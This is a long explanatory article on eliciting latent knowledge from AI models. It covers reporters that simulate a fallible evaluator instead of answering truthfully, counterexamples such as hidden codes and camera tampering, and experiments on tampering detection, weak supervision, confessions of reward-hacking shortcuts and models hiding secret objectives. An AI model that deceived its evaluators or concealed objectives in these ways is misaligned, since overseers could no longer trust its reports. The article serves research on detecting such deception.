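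Real training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some solutions much more easily than others and isn't indifferent in the everyday sense. But a method that produced an honest model in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a simulator in the other would still lack the certainty that the theorem is about. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result. The theorem shows that developers can't guarantee honesty if they have no grounds to exclude the simulator, but it gives no reason to think that a simulator is likely.

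Both theorems also assume that the evaluator is wrong in some cases. In the code example, audits are always right, so a model that perfectly predicts the auditor's verdict is truthful. If the company trains a separate output only on random audits, neither theorem applies to it. That output may still predict badly, since it has only 75 flaws to learn from, but training does not reward it for copying the reviewer. The theorems become relevant again if real audits miss some flaws or if the property has no gold label.

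This definition also assumes that the model answers with a single value instead of a probability. If a patch has a 30% chance of a flaw, the honest answer is "clean", just as it would be at 1%. The company wants to know the 30% figure, so it needs a definition under which an honest model states its own probability. The same problem arises under that definition, because cross-entropy on the reviewer's verdicts rewards the model for reporting the probability that the reviewer will flag the patch rather than the probability that the patch has a flaw.

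Researchers have long known how to reward forecasters for stating their true beliefs about events that people can check later. But as Friedl and colleagues point out, knowing what to reward in a given situation doesn't determine how a trained model will answer in situations where nobody gives a reward.

The first theorem also requires a model that is exactly optimal in training, and a question whose answer doesn't influence the rest of the situation. A real model is only roughly optimal. If the evaluator were wrong once in a million examples, the model might never learn to copy the mistake, but we can't count on that when a reviewer misses 40% of flaws. Both theorems also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for the model.

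### Finding better training answers

Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions by playing a game. One person proposes a training strategy, and another describes a possible situation in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter. The first strategies in their report try to obtain correct labels for cases that would fool an ordinary evaluator.

A trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. The operator knows what really happened and can supply the correct label. The code company could likewise ask engineers to hide flaws from the reviewer.

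This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an ideal observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. The ideal observer would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands, which is a serious problem for the vault. But the company would be very happy with a model that found every flaw an ideal human reviewer could find.

A second idea is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world so that people can label harder cases. This can fail because training a network may produce knowledge with far fewer resources than people need to acquire it in a form they understand. Predicting how a protein folds, for instance, may take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. If a developer lacks the resources to produce all the explanations, the reporter can simulate the best-informed evaluator that the available resources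 allow, and this evaluator can still be fooled.

People could also adopt the predictor's model of the world directly. Imitative generalisation is a proposal to search for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. But the best model for predicting footage may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted such a model could predict what the camera will show but not say whether the diamond is in the vault.

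### Penalising the simulator

The remaining strategies in the 2021 report add a penalty to the loss without changing the training answers. If both reporters fit the answers perfectly, training should select the one with the lower penalty, so the penalty needs to be higher for the simulator.

A penalty on complexity might favour an honest reporter over a simulator, because a simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas an honest reporter needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts. But that mapping becomes more complex as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty may end up favouring the simulator.

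Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in large squares and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. An honest reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. This part of the reporter grows in proportion to the patterns, while the rules people use to describe the objects' movements grow more slowly, so beyond some size a reporter that simulates people is simpler than an honest one.

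Penalising computation time works better, but not reliably. A reporter that simulates the human has to run the human model to answer even one question, whereas an honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already computed. But in a very large predictor, the answer may be spread over so many variables that collecting it takes longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues thought simulation might still be slower if the training questions were hard enough, but they left this open.

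Another penalty increases with how much of the predictor's computation the reporter depends on. Before the predictor can finish the footage, it has to work out that a thief takes the diamond. An honest reporter can answer from this intermediate result, while the simulator needs the finished footage and would therefore receive a higher penalty.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will steal it is still undecided. A dishonest reporter can stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It reports that the diamond is safe, and it receives a smaller penalty than an honest reporter because it finishes earlier.

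The simulator also needs only the footage and the actions, so it would work with almost any predictor, whereas an honest reporter depends on the details of one predictor's internal state. One could penalise reporters that work with many predictors, but a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. This check adds little complexity if the predictor follows simple rules.

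### Checking answers for consistency

An answer that looks reasonable on its own may look suspicious next to others. Suppose people believe that a plan has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This looks harmless to people, but the predictor has learned that it makes tampering 49% likely. The diamond looks safe about half the time with such plans.

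An honest reporter gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence 1%, and treats the two as independent. A simulator reproduces a person's reasoning, so whenever the diamond looks safe, it rates the two explanations as equally likely and hardly ever both true. Averaged over these plans, it gives each a probability of about 25% and both together less than 1%, compared with about 6% if they were independent. A penalty on such unexplained correlations would count against the simulator.

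A more elaborate simulator could avoid the penalty by predicting which correlations people will check and adjusting its answers to remove them. How much work this takes depends mainly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor it could still take less work than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check may well favour honesty.

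A simple version seems worth trying for the code company. Engineers can take a patch in which the reviewer caught a flaw and rewrite it so that the flaw is still present but harder to see. A model that reports honestly should give both versions about the same probability of a flaw, whereas a model that simulates the reviewer should give the rewritten version a lower probability. The rewritten patches are also correctly labelled examples of flaws that the reviewer would probably miss. They may not resemble the flaws he misses in practice, so they can supplement random audits but not replace them.

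### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose strategies. It received 197 proposals, and 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples that the centre had already listed. The centre's *ELK prize results* describes the main approaches, and the table lists some of them with the centre's objection to each.

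| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI system, for example to reconstruct the predictor's state | True answers carry information about the world | The reporter can hide a code in answers that nobody can check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes slightly | A simulator's answer flips suddenly when a thief becomes too quick for the camera | The state might be a list of sentences, in which adding "not" is a small change |
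| Compress the predictor's state until it reveals too little to tell what people will believe | The simulator loses the footage it needs | The compression itself can simulate the evaluator |
| Use the reporter to change one fact in the predictor's state, rerun the predictor and check the new answers | A real change should have sensible consequences | The reporter can treat the change as a signal of which story to tell |
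| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Honesty is easy at first, and each step needs only a small update | A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting, for which simulation is easier to add |
| Train on evaluators of increasing care and extrapolate | A careful enough evaluator would always be right | The reporter may learn to simulate an evaluator only slightly better than those in training |

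The counterexamples aren't equally strong. The Alignment Research Center says that compression does seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder, and that it isn't clear whether such a reporter could run in a reasonable time. Hidden codes are easy to use when the reporter can vary its wording, but much harder when it may answer only "yes" or "no" and its answers must be consistent. The centre needed an additional pessimistic assumption to construct a counterexample for that restricted case.

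Many machine learning researchers hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates. The proposal to train a series of reporters reflects this hope. The counterexample to it works only if translating the predictor's new way of thinking is much more complicated than simulating people. Language models may or may not develop ways of thinking that are this hard to translate as they grow.

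The last proposal in the table resembles the cascade of labels. If the company had verdicts from a reviewer, a more careful second engineer and an auditor, a model could learn how verdicts change as evaluators take more care, and extrapolate beyond the auditor. But nothing in those verdicts would lead it to extrapolate all the way to the truth. Training several reporters and keeping those that agree wouldn't help either, because if training favours simulators, the simulators will agree too.

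### How likely a simulator is

None of these counterexamples comes with a probability, because under the rules of the game a single possible situation defeats a strategy, however unlikely it is. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works for human-level AI systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some strategy would work in every case. The counterexamples don't show how often a method fails in practice, which a company needs to know if it has to decide whether to use a model next month.

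Honest answers are plausibly easier to learn than simulated ones. The predictor has already computed most of what an honest answer requires, so the reporter may need to learn only a short translation. If one direction in a code model's activations already separates flawed patches from clean ones, an honest reporter can read off that direction, while a simulator must also learn which flaws the reviewer notices. Most of the counterexamples assume a predictor whose picture of the world is far larger or stranger than people's, but the picture a model learns from human text and code may not be so strange.

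But language models learn by predicting what people write, including code reviews, so they may already represent what a reviewer would say about a patch. A reporter could reuse this representation as easily as it reuses information about the flaw. Christiano and colleagues considered such reuse but concentrated on a reporter that models people by itself, because preventing reuse wouldn't stop a reporter from doing that. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two answers a language model learns more easily, and researchers have since run some, training models on easy cases and testing them on hard ones.

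Developers can also use more than a model's answers to train it. Friedl and colleagues limit their impossibility claim to training that depends only on behaviour, and suggest methods that inspect a model's internals as a source of feedback. For example, a probe that detects a subtle flaw could reveal a difference between two models that give identical answers in training. The theorem doesn't apply to such training, but the training may still fail. Christiano and colleagues found a possible failure for each of the penalties on complexity and computation, which also depend on more than behaviour.

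### Answers that fit without being true

A reporter can also go wrong without simulating anyone, by reading its answers directly from the predictor's internal state but from the wrong variable. Training checks only whether the answers are right, so it accepts any mapping from words to variables that produces right answers. For example, the word "diamond" might be linked to the variable for an image of a diamond on the camera. In all the training scenes, that image appears exactly when the diamond is there. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it, the reporter reads its variable accurately and answers "yes", although the diamond is gone.

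Wrong dictionaries are easy to find in a large network. Suppose a layer of the code model produces 4,096 numbers for each patch. A probe on that layer has 4,097 adjustable weights, including the offset, and only 1,500 audits to match. Unless many of the activations duplicate one another, it could fit the audits perfectly even if the verdicts were random. The 500 held-out audits would expose such an accidental fit, but not a dictionary that matches the true property on every patch an auditor can judge and departs from it on the rest.

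One of Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for saying that a model knows something suggests a stricter test. The criterion is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the property, and that the model predicts well because of this. If engineers change the variable that supposedly stands for an unchecked input, the model should also change its prediction of what the program does when it receives malicious text. If only the reporter's answer changes, the reporter has probably found the wrong variable. The test is more convincing when the reporter wasn't trained to pass it, because a reporter could learn to fake such changes.

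## Experiments on carrying honest answers over to cases nobody can check

Researchers can't score a model on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they use questions whose answers they know but keep out of training. They train the model on cases with reliable labels, or on labels from a deliberately weak evaluator, then test it on cases the evaluator would get wrong. The code company could do the same by training only on the reviewer's verdicts and saving all its audits for the test.

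Several of these studies measure a method against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of the weak evaluator or of a model that copies it, and the ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true labels. The result is the share of the gap that the method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the method scores 75%, it has recovered half the gap. A model that perfectly simulated the evaluator would recover none of it. Many studies score models by AUROC, which for the code patches would be the chance that a random flawed patch gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

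### Detecting faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault example into data. Each example in its main dataset is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber change the contents of a vault. The program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, all three measurements indicate a diamond that is no longer there. The robber may have taken it after someone added an equally hard rock and overwrote the other two measurements.

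The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, but the training data doesn't show which is which. The test is whether a model can tell them apart. Training a model only to predict the measurements doesn't reward it for making this distinction, because the measurements are the same in both cases.

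As a simple baseline, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the trusted programs alone, hoping it would learn to track the diamond. A more elaborate method uses failed attempts at tampering. When the three measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with one of them, so the researchers trained a probe to tell such programs from trusted ones. They then used this probe to look for tampering in programs where all the measurements agree.

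| Dataset | Training examples | Size of model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 25,000 | 350 million parameters | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | 3,825 | 1.4 billion | Tampering probe did best but stayed far from perfect |
| Rules for editing a text | 5,313 | 7 billion | Tampering probe beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
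| Whether a function is correct | 113,560 | 2 billion | No method beat the baselines |

The paper describes the best methods on the diamond programs as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another.

The last dataset is the most like the code company's problem. Its trusted examples are functions of at most four lines, and its fake positives are wrong functions that pass every test. The model may have been too weak for this task, since it predicted the test results poorly and even training on the true labels gave low scores. The dataset also contains no failed tampering for the probe to learn from. The company would have a similar problem, because it has only a single verdict and no other check to compare it with. To use this method, it would need several checks that fail for different reasons.

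Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the experiment did not test the detector against deliberate attempts to evade it. They acknowledge this limitation.

### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

When a method fails on such a dataset, it may be unclear whether the model knew the answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by teaching their models both the right answers and specific mistakes. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts only sums whose first digit is one too high, so he calls 25 + 31 = 66 true.

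The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In training, the correct answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two differ only when Bob appears. This is a small version of the choice between an honest reporter and an evaluator simulator.

Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. When the test changed only the name and not the difficulty, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap. Probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers instead, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. This rule requires labels only from trusted cases,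 so the code company could use it.

They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. The model reads each question twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false", and the probe turns the two sets of activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from always answering 50%. Such a method is attractive because it can learn from hard questions that nobody has labelled. But CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions. It was also sensitive to wording. On one model, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template and none with a mixture of templates, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

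Another method flags when the model's answer may be wrong but doesn't recover the right one. It records the outputs of probes on all layers for Alice's easy questions, then flags questions whose outputs look unusual by comparison. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

Mallen and colleagues suggest training a probe for security flaws on code that people are sure about, then using it where the model has learned to write insecure code. The code company wants something close to this, but the experiment was easier because the models had learned the right answers from correct labels, and Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that apply when his name appears. The company has only 30 training labels for flaws that its reviewer missed, and its patches contain no cue showing which ones are likely to fool him.

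Researchers still use quirky models as a test, for example in *MechELK* (2026). In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues instead trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by studying the model's answers and by inspecting its activations, though they call the experiment a proof of concept.

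### Strong models with weak supervisors

The quirky experiments trained probes on correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead used labels with mistakes throughout. A small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family learned a task from true labels and then labelled new examples. The paper tested whether a much larger model from the same family, trained on these new labels, would copy the small model or do better.

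| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students, about 25% with the smallest supervisor | An extra loss for confidence raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a series of gradually larger models helped |
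| Predicting which answer people prefer | About 10% | Further training on the task's text without labels helped |

The students almost always beat their supervisors, but they also copied some mistakes. On the language questions, the recovered share would have been 15 percentage points higher if the researchers had used the true labels to choose the best time to stop training. After that point, the students were evidently still learning their supervisors' errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

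This is encouraging evidence that the truth can be easier to learn than an evaluator's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that their setting may make honesty too easy. Training has probably never required a large model to represent a small model's mistakes, but the model may represent human mistakes well because it was trained on so much human writing. They also point out that the pretraining data contains people's answers to similar questions. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit.

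The confidence loss rewards the student for being more confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. This could backfire on the code patches, because a student that gives a subtle flaw a probability of 30% would become more confident by moving towards "clean". The language tasks had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only 5% are positive.

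Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues later found, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), that strong models given plain weak-to-strong training often did worse than their weak supervisors when the new cases differed in kind from the training cases. Their method, which combines several supervisors and learns how much to trust each, beat others by over 30% on unfamiliar data. *Trust Functions* cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the cases differ in this way. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and recommends not training the strong model for too long.

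The relation between inputs and labels can also change. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied this in cell biology rather than with language models. Predictors trained on one cell line still worked moderately well on another, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.40. Prediction at a different time point in the experiment failed, with a correlation of 0.06 for one model that had done well in its original setting. If the code company replaced its reviewer, the old reviewer's verdicts might no longer predict the new reviewer's, even if the patches stayed the same.

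### Labels that agree with one another

If weak labels teach a model mistakes, one could try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model label its own training data, using a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy for the model to predict from the others. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

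$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model assigns after reading the other labelled examples, $I(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance. An example of a contradiction is marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some that lower it, but fewer as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

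They used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for common misconceptions and helpfulness. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Trained on given labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
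| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | |

The given labels are true labels except in the third row, where they are the opinions of single annotators. The last row is the closest to a task that people can't check, because the five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time. ICM still came within a point of training on true labels.

ICM can't find a property that the model doesn't already associate with the question. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Similarly, a model may already have a concept of a security flaw, but it can't work out a company's private rule about which functions its engineers must use.

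Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an AI assistant. Their first announcement reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed one trained with human labels. But a later version of the paper, which uses Claude 4 Sonnet, reports that the two assistants performed equally well on average, with the one trained without human labels better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

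It is also unclear why the method works. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher supervising follow-up experiments reported becoming more sceptical that mutual predictability matters much, after simple methods such as CCS did about as well as a version of ICM for probes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory in which such methods succeed if the pretrained model's expectations already match the data well.

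Coherence alone can't separate the truth from an evaluator's opinion. If a code model can predict well what reviewers overlook, the labels "a reviewer would flag this" could be just as predictable from one another as the labels "this has a flaw". Rare properties are also difficult, because labeling every patch clean is perfectly predictable and right 95% of the time. In mathematics, the rule that two different answers can't both be correct prevents such uniform labeling. The company would need something similar for patches, such as pairs of original and corrected versions.

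### When the truth isn't the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy on these methods. They used data with features that are common in practice to test probes and prompting methods that use no labels, and probes trained on easy labelled questions.

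One such feature is a distraction that is more salient to the model than the truth. The researchers added to mathematics prompts a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were true, but nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

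These results are the most direct evidence that a method can look successful while finding the wrong property. A character's opinion in the prompt is a crude version of the reviewer's opinion. If the model represents the reviewer's opinion more prominently than whether the patch is flawed, the results suggest that a method without labels would probably find the opinion.

A second test is even closer to the code company's problem. The methods had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method trained on this data had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

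Training a probe on number comparisons surprisingly helps it detect malicious commands, but 0.87 is less useful than it sounds when flaws are rare. Suppose an equally good probe ranked the 97,000 patches that the reviewer passed, and the scores of flawed and clean patches followed bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 5% of the clean patches, it would catch about 48% of the 2,000 missed flaws, along with 4,750 false alarms. About one in six flagged patches would be flawed, compared with one in 49 among all the patches the reviewer passed. The ranking would help an auditor decide which patches to examine, but it couldn't replace the audit.

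The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle, but every method gave them scores almost as extreme as those for the mathematics. The company would have the same problem with patches whose safety depends on a file the model can't see.

Combining methods helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so their results don't directly contradict the accuracies that Wen and colleagues report. Canavan and colleagues worry more broadly that such failures would go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results.

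### Telling the model how good its feedback is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback but describe the evaluator in every training prompt, for example as having a strong political bias. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The researchers hope the model has learned to adapt its answers to the description and will do so for this evaluator too.

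In their first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write about politics using articles that all slanted, mildly or strongly, towards one side or the other. The prompts covered 3,240 pairs of requests. One group of models received correct notes on the slant, another received shuffled notes to test whether extra text alone makes a difference, and a third received no notes. Another language model then judged how even-handedly each model treated 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposite political perspectives.

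| Model | Even-handed, per cent |
|---|---|
| Trained without notes | 49.8 |
| Trained with shuffled notes | 49.4 |
| Trained with correct notes, then asked to be unbiased | 64.8 |
| Untrained, asked to be unbiased | 82.0 |

Training on the slanted articles made the model's answers less even-handed, and correct notes prevented a little under half of that decline. The untrained model was still more even-handed than the model trained with correct notes, though it refused more often (8.7% of cases compared with 0.5%). The judge is from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing the direction of the effect rather than its size.

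In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user had added two single digits correctly. Saying that a wrong answer was wrong earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned $s$, which represents how much the evaluator likes agreement. The prompt stated the value of $s$, which was between 0.5 and 1.5 in training and 0 in the test. Correct notes lowered the rate at which the model accepted wrong answers in the test from 47.9% to 21.6%, while shuffled notes left it at 47.6%. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, six of which learned to use the notes and three of which did not.

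The reward explains why the notes helped. If every value of $s$ is equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so training without notes doesn't favour the truth. A model with notes can learn that honest answers earn more whenever $s$ is below 1, which is half of the time. It has therefore already been trained to answer honestly under a fairly strict evaluator and only has to keep doing so when the evaluator becomes stricter. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would become honest if every evaluator in training had rewarded the mistake more than the correction.

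Political slant has a similar advantage because the training articles leaned both ways, so an unbiased article falls between examples the model has seen. The code reviewer, however, errs in only one direction, by missing flaws.

The code company could tag each training example as "verdict from the reviewer" or "verdict from a full audit", then always use the audit tag once the model is in service. The tags, like two separate outputs, keep the verdicts and the audits from conflicting, so the audits need no extra weight. Both methods are limited by how few flaws that the reviewer missed appear in the audits.

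Tags might still do better than a new output because a language model already has associations with the words "full audit", whereas a new output starts without them. The company could check this by training another model with meaningless tags such as "source A" and "source B". If that model does equally well, the meaning of the words doesn't help. Training a model with shuffled tags would show whether the tags matter at all.

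This task is easier than the one Harris and colleagues set, because the audit tag appears in training. Without audits, the company would have to train the model on verdicts from the reviewer and a more careful engineer, then ask it for an audit verdict, which it has never seen. The Alignment Research Center's objection to such extrapolation would then apply, since the model may learn to imitate someone only slightly more careful than the engineer.

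### Which differences the studies covered

The studies changed different things between training and testing, so their results aren't directly comparable. The table lists the changes.

| What changes after training | Tested by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Questions get harder and the model's own answers become wrong | Mallen and colleagues | Best probe recovers 75% of the gap |
| Measurements become fake | Roger and colleagues | Some methods help on three of four datasets |
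| Nothing, but the evaluator makes mistakes throughout | Burns and colleagues | From near 0% to nearly 80% of the gap recovered, depending on task and method |
| Inputs come from a different source | Jeon and colleagues | Plain training often does worse than the weak supervisors |
| Something else is more prominent than the truth | Canavan and colleagues | Most methods follow the distraction |
| Malicious cases appear after almost none in training | Canavan and colleagues | One probe reaches 0.87, the rest at most 0.75 |
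| The prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training | Harris and colleagues | Large improvement, but three of nine runs fail |

The code company faces three difficulties: the property is rare, the evaluator's mistakes all go in the same direction, and the model is fine-tuned on his verdicts. No study combines all three. Each alone has caused some method to fail, so the more favourable results in the table probably overstate how well the methods would work for the company.

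The studies also leave mostly untested the central worry from the previous section, which concerns a model that understands its evaluator as well as it understands the truth. Small supervisor models, Bob's simple rules and a character's stated opinion are all poor substitutes for a human expert whose mistakes the model has learned from millions of pages. Every study also needed true labels for its test, so none could examine knowledge that people lack altogether. The impossibility theorems don't establish how a real model would behave in either case. None of the studies trained a model to evade the method being tested.

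The company can run a cheap experiment of the same design on its own data. Suppose the 3,000 flaws its reviewer caught fall into ten equally common kinds. The company could pick one kind, relabel half of its 300 patches as clean to imitate a reviewer who overlooks that kind, and hold back the other half for testing. If a method still gives the held-back patches a high probability of a flaw, it has resisted the error in its training labels. With 150 test flaws, the standard error of the share caught is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the ten missed flaws in the held-out audits. Flaws the reviewer catches are probably easier to recognise than those he misses, so failure would be stronger evidence against a method than success would be for it.

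## Training models to report on themselves, and training against detectors

An audit can determine whether a patch has a flaw, but not whether the model noticed it. A model that calls a flawed patch clean may have missed the flaw, or it may have recognised it and given the answer it expected the reviewer to give. The hidden property in this case is a fact about the model, as are the objective it pursues and whether it broke its instructions. Nobody can look up such facts for a model that wasn't built for testing, so researchers usually put a property into a model themselves and test whether a method finds it.

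### Rewarding confessions separately

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning finds a shortcut that earns the reward without solving the problem. If admitting this costs the model its reward, training teaches it to keep quiet. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this cost. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises their work, the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for honesty doesn't depend on how well it did the task. Training then has three steps:

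1. The model attempts the task and earns a reward for the result.
2. It writes a confession about what it did.
3. The confession earns a reward for honesty alone, and the reward for the task stays the same whatever the model admits.

For example, suppose the shortcut earns 1 and an honest confession earns 0.5. A model that took the shortcut gets 1.5 if it admits this and 1 if it denies it. If admitting the shortcut cancelled the task reward, the model would get 0.5 for admitting it and 1 for denying it. Separate rewards therefore encourage the model to admit the shortcut, but not to avoid it. The builder can use the confessions to find and repair faults in the task. If the builder instead penalises whatever the model confesses, the model again loses reward by being honest.

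According to *Split Personality Training*, the confessions had low false negative rates, meaning they seldom left out misbehaviour. This alone doesn't show that the confessions are accurate, since a model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives.

The method also needs a grader who can tell whether a confession is true. The grader can check logs to see whether a model ran a forbidden command. No log records whether the model noticed a flaw, so on questions like that the grader can reward only confessions that sound plausible, and the model may learn to write what the grader would believe.

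Confession training changes the weights that the model uses for its main task, so it could make the model worse at that task. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is off while the model does its main task, so training it can't affect how the model does that task.

### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model that learns to admit small factual mistakes will also admit to a hidden objective. They call the method self-report fine-tuning:

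1. They had GPT-4.1 generate 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer.
2. They put each question into two short conversations. The assistant answers correctly in one and wrongly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so that it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

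They then gave the model four long jobs, each with and without a secret second objective. In one, the model had to book travel for conference visitors. The secret objective was to use only American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. The prompt told the model to keep this confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.98 and falsely confessed in 0% to 1% of the runs without a secret objective. These figures imply that it confessed in about 97% of the runs with one. With further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the job, compared with none from the original model.

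Even a 1% rate of false confessions matters when real cases are rare. In the experiment, half of the runs had a hidden objective. If 10 out of 10,000 sessions had one, the model would confess truthfully in about 10 sessions and falsely in about 100, so only about one confession in eleven would be true.

Fine-tuning changed the model's answers under questioning, but the model completed its secret objectives about as often as before. A second model that read the transcripts was no better at noticing those objectives. The confessions described what the prompt had told the model to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

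In one variation, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation. Detection fell sharply on two jobs, and questioning recovered no details on any job. The model seems to need training on making the mistakes as well as on admitting them.

In the other, they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when the training admissions agreed with the truth but not with the model's belief, and much of it returned when they agreed with the model's belief but not with the truth.

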